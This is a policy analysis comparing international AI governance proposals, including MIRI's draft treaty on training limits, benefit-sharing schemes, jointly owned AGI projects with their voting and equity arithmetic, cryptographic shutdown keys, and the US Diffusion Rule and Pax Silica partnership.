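The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence to be extremely dangerous, wants a much stricter bargain. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which members would stop developing more capable general-purpose AI, possibly for decades. In return, they could keep using their chips for existing AI systems and other safe purposes.

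The draft limits training by the number of calculations it takes:

| Calculations used to train a model | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve, and developers may use only listed methods |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

The upper limit was slightly below what developers had used for models near the frontier in August 2025. The draft also bans research into better general-purpose training methods and more powerful AI chips, since either would make the limits less effective.

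Members would have 120 days to put every large group of chips in a declared facility. A group counts as large if it has more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The owners would keep their chips, and inspectors would check that the chips were running permitted work.

Chip sales between members would normally be approved, and sales to outsiders refused. Scher and colleagues present the right to make and own chips as a positive reason to join. But this right is partly protection from a threat, because members could impose sanctions on an outsider that worked towards superintelligence and, if sanctions failed, go further to disrupt its programme.

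The draft treats chip-making equipment more strictly than chips, because AI chips are useful for only a few years, while a chip factory could supply a country long after it had left. Even a sale between members would need the consent of an Executive Council, which would consider the risk that the buyer might later withdraw. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had the same problem with North Korea, which developed its nuclear program while a member and then withdrew.

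Scher and colleagues admit that governments are not yet worried enough to sign such a treaty. Part of the draft is also already out of date. It lets members keep running existing models partly because models in August 2025 did not seem capable enough to speed up AI research substantially. AI systems now do a growing share of the leading companies' research, so inspectors would have to monitor how members use models as well as how they train them. The draft's commentary warned that delay would make this kind of monitoring harder.

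### What different countries would get

| Country | Chips for Peace | Certification | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor country | Subsidised AI, computing power, training or cash | AI trade with members, and help with monitoring companies | The right to buy and run chips, with no share of the regular budget to pay |
| Chip-producing ally | A say in joint export controls, but no sales to outsiders that members want to exclude | Sales to certified countries, but possibly not to others | Supervised sales to members, with a possible cap on production |
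| United States | Its lead and more support for its export controls, in return for sharing benefits | Control over how it regulates its own companies | A Chinese halt and a veto, in return for its lead |
| China | Membership undecided | Membership if it meets the standards | A veto equal to America's and access to foreign chips, in return for its own halt |

Chips for Peace offers poor countries the most, and O'Keefe wants them to help design the benefits from the start. But the offer depends on rich members' willingness to pay, and it competes with Chinese technology that comes with fewer conditions. Certification would be a small burden for a poor country if the new organisation monitored companies on the country's behalf. However, a country that exported hardly anything made with AI would gain little from protected access to AI markets.

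Access to chips would give a poor country with no large data centres little reason to join MIRI's agreement, because outsiders could still rent computing power in members' data centres and use AI systems that run there, unless members later stopped allowing this. The country would also benefit from a lower risk of catastrophe whether or not it joined. Sanctions, or pressure from the United States and China, would probably matter more to its decision.

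Chip-producing allies have the most bargaining power, because export controls fail if one of them keeps selling. O'Keefe expects them to want formal procedures that restrain the more powerful members. MIRI's draft offers them less than that, since only the United States and China start with seats on the Executive Council. Its ban on research into better chips would also hurt the companies that make these countries valuable as allies. Taiwan is a special case because China claims it. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without becoming a member, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

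The United States would find the first two plans easier to accept because it could keep its lead. MIRI's draft would take away that lead, although Scher and colleagues estimated that the lead was small. They thought that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

China would have little reason to support a club that existed to preserve an American lead, but MIRI's draft would make it an equal partner. The draft would also make it easier for China to buy foreign AI chips, which American export controls restrict, though the United States would keep a veto over chip-making equipment.

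### What a country can keep after it leaves

Access to AI can mean many things. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, separate the resources used to develop AI, access to finished systems, and the money AI earns. Within each group, some benefits are much easier to withdraw than others:

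| Benefit | Value to the recipient | Can the provider withdraw it? | Does it help a member that defects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Development resources** | | | |
| Chips | High, if the country has electricity and engineers | Not usually | Yes, for a few years |
| Cloud computing | Similar, without the cost of a data centre | Yes | Only until access ends |
| Data, training and technical knowledge | Lasting, if trained people stay | No | Yes |
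| **Access to systems** | | | |
| AI on the provider's servers | Immediate, for people with internet access | Yes | Only until access ends |
| Open-weight models | Similar, and local developers can adapt them | No | Yes |
| **Financial proceeds** | | | |
| Money | High, because the recipient chooses how to spend it | Only future payments | Yes, though it may not buy restricted chips |

Development resources could help a country build its own AI industry, but they are much less useful separately than together. A country gains little from chips without people who can use them, and skilled people often leave. According to Dennis and colleagues, only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were reported to have stayed there in 2022.

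A country with access to finished AI systems avoids most of the cost of developing them. But in January 2025, a $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription cost at least 20% of average income in the poorest group of countries. AI of a given performance level has become much cheaper since then, but about a third of the world's people lacked reliable internet access when the report appeared.

Money is the most flexible benefit, and it could come from several sources. Under a Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. Governments could tax AI profits and increase foreign aid, or a public fund could buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends. But companies have duties to their shareholders, and voters may object to sending large sums abroad.

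A benefit that the provider can withdraw gives members a reason to keep to the agreement. Suppose a state loses 6 units of value a year by giving up its own frontier AI programme, as membership requires, and receives benefits worth 10. If the provider delivers chips that will last five years, the state can leave after one year, keep the chips and regain the 6 units a year. If the provider offers the same computing power through the cloud, a state that leaves regains 6 units a year but loses 10, so it stays.

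The same feature makes joining riskier. Suppose the state cannot quickly restart its programme, so it bears the cost of 6 even if the provider breaks its promise. Joining in return for cloud access is then worthwhile only if the state thinks there is more than a 60% chance that the provider will keep supplying it. If the state instead receives the chips before it gives anything up, it does not need to trust the provider to keep supplying it.

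### Sharing benefits or sharing power

In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, Justen (2024) presents sharing the benefits of AI with other states as a trade that could serve American interests. The United States could use these benefits to bring states into a coalition on safe AI, such as Chips for Peace. It could also use them to protect its lead in AI, for example by offering Taiwan security and money in return for chips and stricter export controls. A secure lead might give American developers time for more safety work, but Justen warns that they might instead use it to advance AI faster than safety research could keep up.

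The United States could trade access to systems one to three generations old, or to models built for narrow uses such as healthcare, instead of the best models. It could also monitor how recipients used a model, restrict its answers or limit its speed. Each restriction makes sharing safer but reduces what the recipient gains.

These benefits might be enough for a country with no frontier AI programme, but probably not for China. If China stopped its most advanced development in return for access to American models, the United States could later withdraw that access and keep control of a far more powerful technology. Justen argues that the United States might therefore have to share power as well as benefits. For example, it could share the trained parameters of its best models or give China a veto over important decisions about their development and use. MIRI's draft includes a similar veto,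 but member states would use it to govern a halt.

Justen also suggests ways to make American promises more believable. The two sides could move in small steps, with China pausing its programme without dismantling it, so that it could resume if the United States broke the deal. This protects China but also makes it easier for China to break the deal.

The provider could also place something valuable in escrow with a neutral third party and lose it if it breaks its promise. In the example above, a state that sees only a 50% chance of continued cloud access would not join. It would join if it were to receive a deposit worth a little more than 2 a year whenever the provider failed to deliver, because that would raise its expected gain to just over 6. The two sides would still need someone they both trusted to decide who had broken the agreement.

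A deposit might not restrain a country that expected AI to give it overwhelming military and economic power. Justen regards this problem as unsolved, and it is serious for any deal that lets one country keep a growing lead. States may need to reach an agreement while several of them can still penalize a country that cheats.

Offering benefits could also encourage the behaviour an agreement is supposed to stop. If the United States offers states benefits for slowing their AI programmes, some may speed them up first to get a better deal. Justen also warns that selective offers could anger the states that receive less, and that a very generous offer could signal that AI is decisive and so intensify the race.

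### Five difficulties with sharing benefits

Dennis and colleagues discuss five problems that could arise no matter what countries share. One is that sharing may be redundant, because markets already spread AI quickly. People in more than 150 countries had downloaded Meta's open-weight Llama 2, and companies sell their hosted systems almost everywhere. A counterargument is that many people still can't afford heavy use or lack a good connection, but this supports sharing more on humanitarian grounds than on strategic ones. A government that can buy nearly everything it wants has little reason to accept safety rules in exchange for the rest, so a club would need to offer large subsidies or something that outsiders can't buy.

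Large-scale sharing may also be politically impossible. In 2023 only five of 31 wealthy countries met the UN's target of spending 0.7% of national income on foreign aid. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with internet infrastructure and AI applications for health, farming and public services. These are fairly safe to share, and governments that want to open new markets for their companies have a reason to fund them. Small programmes could build trust but are unlikely to persuade a state to give up an important AI project.

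Wider access could also increase the risks that the agreement is meant to reduce. More people could misuse powerful systems, and more developers might compete at the frontier and neglect safety testing. Providers can reduce these dangers by keeping models on their own servers and checking how customers use cloud computing. Controls built into chips might eventually help, but they need more research. These measures are more convincing for hosted systems than for chips or open-weight models, which providers can't easily take back.

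Geopolitical rivalry limits how much AI governments will share. They already restrict chip exports, and they may become less generous as AI becomes more important to military and economic power. They could remove the most sensitive capabilities before sharing a system, but these may be hard to separate from the useful ones. Rivalry can also make governments more generous, since the United States and China both want other countries to use their technology. But governments may use that access to reward political loyalty more than safety, as they often did with nuclear aid.

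Powerful states could also use sharing to coerce weaker ones. They could restrict a technology that would otherwise spread through trade, then offer to lift the restriction in return for concessions. Or they could wait until a country's public services depended on a foreign AI system, then threaten to switch it off. Dennis and colleagues want poorer countries to help design any agreement and to receive credible assurances that the benefits will continue.

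An agreement could allow a provider to withdraw access only after an independent body confirmed that a member had broken the safety rules. A member could then vote against the provider at the United Nations, for example, without risking its access. A country could also keep an open-weight model ready as a substitute, which would protect it from coercion but weaken the penalty for breaking the rules.

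## Proposals for a jointly owned AI project

Countries could part-own an AI project and share its profits, rather than rely on access that a provider can withdraw. Some proposals would also give them a vote.

William MacAskill gives the most detailed plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). It adapts Intelsat's ownership shares and weighted votes to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which MacAskill defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The project would hire one or more AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise be. Members would need the project's approval to train a model outside it using more than 10²⁷ calculations, and inspectors would check that the model could not do much to automate AI research.

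MacAskill expects many of the details to be wrong and does not currently plan to develop the idea further, but the proposal is specific enough to show who would control the project.

### MacAskill's shares and votes

The project's nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making chips. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out to make it easier for China to join later. In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a newsletter version of the plan, he adds that Taiwan could invest under the name Chinese Taipei and might get cheaper shares in return for providing chip factories.

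| Shareholders | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| Countries in good standing | 10%, half of it split equally and half by population |
| Other countries, companies and individuals | 23%, sold in stages |

Most decisions need a simple majority of votes, and votes depend on equity, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions include which company develops the AI, what limits to put on its goals, when to deploy a model and whether to change the treaty. These need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

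If every share carries a vote, a major decision needs 66.7 points out of 100. The United States would need 14.7 points from other shareholders, but they couldn't pass anything without it because they have only 48 points in total. The nine founders have 67 points, just enough to pass a major decision by themselves if they all agreed. If a founder with more than a third of a point dissented, they would need votes from outside the group.

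Any four founders could block a major decision, however few shares they held, because the other five would be too few to pass it. The four chip-producing countries could block one together. Without the founders' rule, even all eight of America's partners together could not block anything, because they hold 15 points and blocking takes more than 33.3.

The plan does not make clear which shares count towards the total. Companies and individuals can buy shares but cannot vote. Countries in good standing receive shares without joining, but the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members. The answer matters a great deal:

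| Shares that count | Total points | US share of votes | Extra points the US needs for two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shares | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| All except the reserved 10% | 90 | 57.8% | 8.0 |
| All except the 23% for sale, if companies and individuals buy it | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| Only the founders' shares | 67 | 77.6% | None |

The United States alone would have two thirds of the votes whenever 78 points or fewer counted, which could happen early on, before other countries had bought shares. The founders' rule would then be the only check on American control. MacAskill's draft treaty omits that rule, so the United States might be able to amend the treaty alone.

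Only countries with more than 1% of the investment would get board seats. If every country qualified for the reserved shares, even India, the most populous, would get only about 0.9% and would have to buy more shares to get a seat.

These terms are temporary, like those of Intelsat's first agreement. Members would replace them within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. Europe accepted Intelsat's interim terms partly because it expected to be in a stronger position later. Members of an AGI project might instead be in a weaker position, because by then the United States might need less of their money, talent and equipment.

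### Rewards for restraint and exclusion from trade

A country could benefit from the project without joining it, provided it did not train models above the 10²⁷ limit without permission or attack members, including by cyberattack. It would receive some of the reserved shares, and it could trade in AI products and buy restricted access to the project's models. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. A country that broke the conditions would lose these benefits and all AI-related trade.

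MacAskill wants countries outside the project to benefit from it so that they have less reason to steal its models or race against it. The Montreal Protocol similarly allowed non-members to be exempted from its import bans if they cut ozone-depleting substances as much as members did. Offering benefits to non-members suits an AGI project, which needs restraint from every capable country but money from only a few.

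Full members would also get profits in proportion to their investment, a say in decisions and the right to buy frontier chips. A country with no plans to train frontier models would give up almost nothing to be in good standing, so the chips may be its strongest reason to become a full member. But deciding whether a country is in good standing counts as a major decision, so outsiders' benefits would depend on a vote they might have no part in.

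Except for chips, the exclusion from trade would be as hard to enforce as the import bans in the certification plan.

### Why the United States and others might join

The United States would get money and researchers from other countries, first claim on new chips, and promises from supplier countries not to sell to states not in good standing. MacAskill also thinks some American researchers would be more willing to work for an international project than for a purely national one.

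Other countries could also put pressure on the United States by withholding chips or chip-making machines, selling them to China, closing their markets to American AI or building a rival project, as European countries built Airbus to compete with Boeing. Some might even threaten cyberattacks or military strikes. MacAskill recommends that America's partners form a coalition before they negotiate, to gain more bargaining power. He argues that their threats might not need to be very credible, because the plan requires little of the United States. But such small concessions would also bring its partners little benefit.

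Sharing costs is probably a weak reason for the United States to join. The eight other founders would contribute only 15%, and American companies already pay for frontier AI. The US government would save money only if it would otherwise pay for a national project.

MacAskill expects the American decision to depend on how leaders see AI. If they compare it to electricity or the internet, cost sharing matters relatively more. If they expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, they might accept much larger costs, and more extreme threats from other countries would become more plausible. MacAskill thinks leaders are more likely to hold the first view, but that the project is more likely to happen if they hold the second.

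The main reason for other countries to join is that if the United States built AGI alone, they would have little control over it and might lose most of their power. A small stake would be better than that, but this argument holds only if the United States would honour the stake once it had AGI.

### Four other ways to divide ownership

*An American partnership with its allies.* *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a project that the United States, its democratic allies and AI companies would jointly fund. Belfield expects the US government to make the decisions after notifying or consulting the others, because voting would risk deadlock or the United States being outvoted. The computers would be in the United States. Allies would use the models over the internet, or through licensed organisations that kept copies in their own countries.

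Belfield compares this to the Joint Strike Fighter, a military aircraft programme whose partner countries fall into three tiers. The tiers reflect how much each country paid, how much technology it receives, which contracts it can bid for and how soon it gets the aircraft.

Allies could try to get better terms by threatening to start their own project. They have Dutch chip-making machines, East Asian chip factories, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity in Canada, France and Scandinavia. But East Asian allies depend on American protection against China, so Belfield considers this a distant second-best.

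*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes leaving development to one or more private companies and encouraging people, funds and governments around the world to buy shares in them. Investors from any one country might be able to own up to about 20%. The host government, probably the United States, would still regulate the companies but would promise not to nationalise them, tax away their profits or force foreigners to sell their shares.

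Some shares could carry more votes than others. Bostrom's example has three classes, with one, ten and a thousand votes per share. If a company had 990 shares of the first class and ten of the third, the owners of those ten would receive 1% of the profits and have 91% of the votes. Bostrom would like both profits and votes to be widely spread, but the shares with the most votes might go only to citizens of countries that accepted a framework for responsible AI.

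This plan is closest to present practice, since foreigners can already buy shares in companies such as Alphabet and Meta. It needs no treaty and little public money. Its benefits would go mostly to people who are already wealthy. Even so, Bostrom calculates that ownership would be less unequal than if all Americans, and no one else, held equal shares in a national project.

In an online discussion of the paper *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI*, critics objected that the plan would legitimise a huge windfall for founders and early investors. Bostrom replied that governments could tax extreme gains more heavily without confiscating them. But most of the tax on an American company's profits would go to the United States, so other governments have a reason to prefer a treaty organisation.

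*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that mid-sized economies combine their computers, data and researchers in a project without the United States and China. In October 2025, the G7 countries other than the United States had computing power equal to about 79,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, compared with 231,000 in China and 1,079,000 in the United States. The paper argues that careful research choices could make up for some of this gap, as they did for the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral.

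They also note that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. The figure overstates the available talent because it includes people who have spent their careers in the United States and may not want to leave.

Members would have guaranteed access to the models and could receive licences in proportion to what they contributed. The founding countries would set the voting rules. The project would have no American majority owner, but it would still need chips from American companies, and the US government could block exports of those chips.

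Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a single, highly secure facility with a monopoly on advanced AI. Members would ban training runs above a set size everywhere else. The suggested limit was 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of what Belfield estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4. Members would also deny AI chips, chip designs and chip-making equipment to countries that refused to sign or broke the rules.

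All signatories would share the benefits, starting with scientific discoveries such as new medicines. Sharing a discovery with another country costs little, so existing members would have little reason to keep new ones out. But the facility would vet its research before sharing it, even with member states, and only selected scientists could work there, so a country could be a member without learning how the most powerful systems worked.

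Hausenloy and colleagues give no voting rule or formula for dividing profits, and they do not address whether governments would agree to the plan. *Taking control* (2023) combines MAGIC with a worldwide limit on training, so that MAGIC's researchers would not have to race against anyone. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains a draft treaty for such a limit.

| Proposal | Who owns it | Who votes | Who profits |
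|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's project | Countries, companies and individuals | Countries, by equity, with an American majority | Shareholders, including countries in good standing |
| Allied partnership | The United States, allies and companies | The United States decides and consults the others | Partners, on negotiated terms, with the United States gaining most |
| Open Global Investment | Shareholders around the world | Shareholders, by class of share | Shareholders, after tax |
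| Oxford blueprint | Countries other than the United States and China | Left to the founders | Members, through access and licences |
| MAGIC | Member states | Not specified | Member states, by an unspecified formula |

### Whether a minority owner could enforce its rights

If the United States stopped paying dividends to the other owners of MacAskill's project, they could not enforce the project's agreements without its vote. Enforcement is a major decision that requires two thirds of the votes, and the other owners together hold less than that. The draft treaty does not bar an owner from voting in its own case or provide for an independent court. A minority owner would therefore have a legal claim but no way to enforce it inside the organisation.

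The United States could also reduce dividends within the rules, because the list of major decisions does not include prices or dividends. Suppose the project could make $100 billion a year in profit and American customers accounted for 80% of its sales. If the United States voted to cut prices until the profit disappeared, it would lose $52 billion in dividends, but American customers would save $80 billion. A country with 1% of the shares and 0.2% of the sales would lose $1 billion in dividends, and its customers would save only $200 million. Intelsat reduced this problem by adjusting each member's investment to match its use, but MacAskill's plan has no such rule.

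Under Open Global Investment, foreign shareholders could go to court, which protects them better than an untested treaty as long as the host government respects its own courts. But the US government can already limit foreign ownership of sensitive companies, restrict foreign investors' votes and access to information, and require companies to fill government orders first. Congress could also change the law.

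Bostrom hopes that wealthy and politically powerful Americans would defend the company because they owned shares in it too. This might protect foreigners against nationalisation, which would hurt every shareholder. It would protect them much less against a law that took votes or profits only from foreigners, since American shareholders might gain from such a law.

Allies in Belfield's partnership would have no votes, but they could leave. Members would decide on each new generation of computers separately, every one or two years, so an ally that felt cheated could refuse to pay for the next one. Refusing would protect its future payments but would not recover what it had already contributed. Britain and Canada, for example, gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, but the United States shut them out of its decisions and denied them access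 to the bomb after the war.

Partners can put pressure on the United States only while it needs something from them. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that the leading project would gain power relative to everyone else if AI could improve quickly without outside help. The Netherlands, which supplies chipmaking machines, and Taiwan, which supplies chips, would have influence over an AI boom that needed new hardware, but much less over one driven by better software on existing chips.

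A record of keeping promises would help, as Justen argues in *Sharing the AI Windfall*. But other governments might still refuse a deal if they believed, even wrongly, that AI would soon let the United States break its word with little consequence to itself.

### Data centres, split models and shutdown keys

Since courts and votes may not restrain a host government, MacAskill and Bostrom also suggest physical and technical safeguards.

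MacAskill would put half of the project's computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries. If the United States seized the project, its partners could keep the data centres on their own territory, which would make a seizure less rewarding. But the United States would still have half the computing power and could use other computers that American companies owned. Spreading the computers out can also slow training. In an experiment Belfield cites, training a small model across separate sites took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long.

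MacAskill would also encrypt the trained model and divide it among the founders, so that nobody could use it unless six of the nine agreed. Forethought mentions Shamir's secret sharing as a way to split the encryption key. The key is the point where a curve crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each founder knows a different point on the curve. For a six-of-nine rule, the curve is a polynomial of degree five, so any six points determine it, but five points are consistent with every possible key.

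This protects a stored model well, but computers normally have to decrypt a model to run or train it. A government that controlled the building could try to copy the model while it was decrypted. The company that developed the model would also know how to train another one, and the leading candidates to develop it are mostly American.

Shared shutdown switches would let partners threaten the project more directly. In Bostrom's version, each of several countries holds a cryptographic key and regularly sends signed messages to the American data centres, which stop working if too few messages arrive. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, any six could shut the data centres down by withholding their messages, but no smaller group could, so a single country could not extract concessions by threatening a shutdown on its own.

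However, the host government physically controls the machines and might be able to remove the switch before anyone used it. Using the switch would also end the partners' own access and dividends, so they would probably be more willing to use it to stop a military threat than to recover an unpaid dividend.

MacAskill's plan gives the leaders of all founding countries access to switches that destroy the chips, but he concedes that the United States might not accept this. A milder version would let each founder destroy only the chips it owned. The other founders could then deny the United States the use of their chips, but could not stop it from using its own.

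Only the founders would have these safeguards. China could buy shares, but it would not host any of the project's data centres, hold part of the model or have access to a shutdown switch. It would have to give up independent frontier training for a stake it could not protect, so the shares alone are unlikely to persuade it to join.

### What a 1% stake might return

Suppose a country of 10 million people wants to buy 1% of a project like MacAskill's. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading computing cluster and a training run will together cost about $27 billion in 2028. MacAskill wants to train on at least three times the usual scale, so assume that the project needs $80 billion and the country pays $800 million. The other assumptions are only illustrations:

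- The project has a 50% chance of success, and the shares are worthless if it fails.
- If it succeeds, it pays out profits of $40 billion a year for ten years, starting in the fourth year. The shares are worth nothing after that.
- The country discounts future money at 8% a year.

If the project succeeds, the country would receive $400 million a year, and those payments are worth about $2.13 billion today. With a 50% chance of failure, the stake is worth $1.07 billion, about $265 million more than it costs.

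This assumes that the United States will certainly pay. If the investing country sees a 30% chance that a successful project will pay it nothing, its stake is worth $746 million on average, $54 million less than it cost. The country breaks even if it is about 75% confident of being paid. If the project were an American company that paid 21% tax on its profits, and the shares cost the same, the country would need to be 95% confident to break even.

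By staying in good standing, the country would also receive about 0.03% of the shares free, worth roughly $13 million a year if the project succeeded. It would get these shares whether or not it became a member, so they do not affect the decision to invest. A stake of exactly 1% would not earn a board seat, which requires more than 1%.

The country might still buy the stake as insurance, because if AI replaced many of its workers, its tax revenue could fall just as the project's profits rose. With profits of $4 trillion a year, a 1% stake would pay $40 billion. But the stake would also be least reliable then, because the United States could keep an extra $1.9 trillion a year by refusing to pay the other shareholders, compared with $19 billion in the original example.

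## Pax Silica and the American offer of chips and AI

No government has offered others a share in an AI project like the ones in those proposals. The United States has instead used sales of chips and AI to influence other countries. In January 2025 it planned to ration chips by sorting countries into tiers according to how much it trusted them. By that December it was recruiting several countries from the middle tier to join Pax Silica, a partnership to secure the supply chains behind AI.

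### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last week in office. The rule divided the world into three groups:

| Group | Countries | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan | Almost unrestricted |
| Middle | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and the UAE | By licence, up to about 50,000 chips per country through 2027 |
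| Bottom | About two dozen countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia | Blocked |

A country in the middle group could obtain more chips in several ways:

- Orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count towards the limit.
- Its government could double the limit to about 100,000 chips by signing an agreement with the United States to align its export controls and security standards.
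- A local company that met strict security standards could buy up to 320,000 chips over two years.
- An approved American or allied cloud company could build data centres there, but could put no more than 7% of its AI computing power in any one country in the group.

The doubled limit was a club benefit because it rewarded governments that helped enforce American export controls. But it helped only countries that wanted more than 50,000 chips, and few did, since even most G7 countries had less computing power than that many chips provide.

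Countries probably resented being ranked more than they resented the limit itself. According to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed*, the UAE, India and Singapore objected to the idea that they had to stay at least a generation behind the frontier. Poland and Switzerland complained too. The European Commission objected that the rule split the EU, with 10 member states in the top group and 17 outside it.

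The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before most of it was due to take effect, so no one can know how many governments would have aligned their export controls with America's in return for more chips.

### Gulf chip deals and the AI Exports Program

President Trump toured the Gulf that same week and replaced the general limit with individual deals. A preliminary agreement reportedly let the UAE import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, mostly for data centres run by American companies. That annual figure was ten times the total that the rule's basic limit allowed through 2027. In return, the UAE promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as powerful as those it built at home, and to tighten its controls to keep chips from reaching China.

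Approvals came more slowly. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

For other buyers, the administration created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. Groups of companies assemble packages of chips, data centres, models and applications, and federal agencies help finance the sales. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, promoted the program at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Partnering on American AI Exports*. Kratsios also announced an initiative to include companies from partner countries. But the Atlantic Council found no mention of it in the Commerce Department's March guidance, and foreign companies appeared to be ineligible to join the groups. The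 program therefore helps other countries buy American AI but gives their companies little part in supplying it.

### Who has signed Pax Silica

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 under Jacob Helberg, its under secretary for economic affairs. The initiative covers minerals, energy, chip-making, data centres, networks and AI models. At the Hudson Institute, Helberg presented it as part of a race to make American-led systems "the global default".

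The State Department chose partners largely for what they could contribute. Japan and South Korea make chips, Australia has minerals, India has engineers, and Qatar and the UAE have energy and money to invest. Of the first ten signatories, India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the UAE had been in the Diffusion Rule's middle group.

| Date | Governments that signed the Pax Silica Declaration |
|---|---|
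| December 2025 | Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United States |
| January and February 2026 | Qatar, UAE, India |
| By the June 2026 summit | Finland, Norway, Philippines, Sweden |
| Announced at the June summit | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, EU, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, Netherlands, Panama |

The table names 23 signatories, taken mostly from The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) and IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026). The latest full count, from August 2026, is 25. It comes from *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, a timeline by ITIF, an American technology policy institute. Lithuania's foreign minister said in September that the country planned to join (Daily Baltic's *Budrys*, 2026), but there is no report that it has signed.

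Two further documents have different signatories. The State Department presented a statement on "AI opportunity" at the June summit, and 35 countries had signed it by August. On 15 November, the seven founders, Qatar, the UAE and India signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting AI technology and infrastructure. None of the governments that joined in June signed it, so an inner group may be forming.

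A country with something essential to offer can evidently join the discussions without signing. The Netherlands, which produces chip-making machines, attended the first summit but until June declined repeated American requests to sign. Taiwan is a partner but still has not signed.

### What signatories promise

The *Pax Silica Declaration* is a statement of intent about supply chains, worded with verbs such as "affirm", "recognize" and "believe". Its signatories want to reduce excessive dependence on unreliable suppliers and to cooperate in protecting sensitive technology, and they intend to take "complementary actions as appropriate" against unfair trade practices. The text contains no deadline, membership fee, inspection, voting rule or penalty, and it does not name China.

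The American commitment is equally loose. Signatories will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. The declaration does not define "trusted partners", reserve chips for anyone or promise that access will last.

NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* shows that the original version also recalled President Trump's call for American leadership in economic diplomacy. The version on the Lithuanian government's website omits that paragraph. The United States lost nothing by the change, which may have made the text easier for European governments to sign.

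The San Francisco Declaration adds five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and technology security. Its purpose is to prevent the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology, according to Combs's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026). Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that the declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions.

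Pax Silica is an alliance for supply chains and AI adoption, with little safety regulation. Its members have not agreed to test models for dangerous abilities, limit training or report accidents. Signatories of the AI opportunity statement even commit to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Helberg told the June summit that governments should approach AI mainly through "the lens of opportunity" rather than restriction.

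Pax Silica includes loose versions of the benefit sharing and non-proliferation in Chips for Peace, but not its safety rules. It could later help with safety, because its members include many of the governments that would have to cooperate on any chip controls. But states that joined to get more AI with fewer rules may not agree to accept less AI and more rules.

### What they are offered, and what anyone has paid for

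| Offer | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Help in buying American AI | The United States has promised signatories a "concierge" service |
| Pax Pass, for faster shipping of AI goods | A pilot in Panama, with up to $50 million proposed |
| Pax Silica Fund, for minerals, factories and chip supply chains | $250 million proposed, with no confirmed spending |
| Private and state investment | Proposed money from SoftBank of Japan, Temasek of Singapore and Mubadala of the UAE |
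| Foundry School, for training in advanced manufacturing | An agreement between the State Department and Stanford University to develop courses |
| Economic security zones for factories and research | One announced in the Philippines and another planned in Kazakhstan |
| Working groups | Five, set up by the ten San Francisco signatories |

Pax Pass is the most specific of these. Shippers would submit cargo for checks in advance, AI would assess the risk, and customs officers would clear trusted shipments faster. At the June summit, the State Department said it was committing $50 million to the scheme. Its funding notice, *NOFO FY26 Pax Silica AI Assistance Project 2*, lists the same sum as "pending availability of funds" and gives 30 September as the expected start date.

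As of 17 November, Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not confirm that anyone had received an award. The project's public listing showed total funding of $0, although this may be an error.

The State Department announced in March 2026 that it intended to work with Congress to allocate the money for the $250 million fund. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Helberg called the fund a great way to "leverage public dollars", and the department hopes it will attract much larger private investments. Bureaucracy Times could not tell from the records it examined whether Congress had approved any of the money or the department had spent any.

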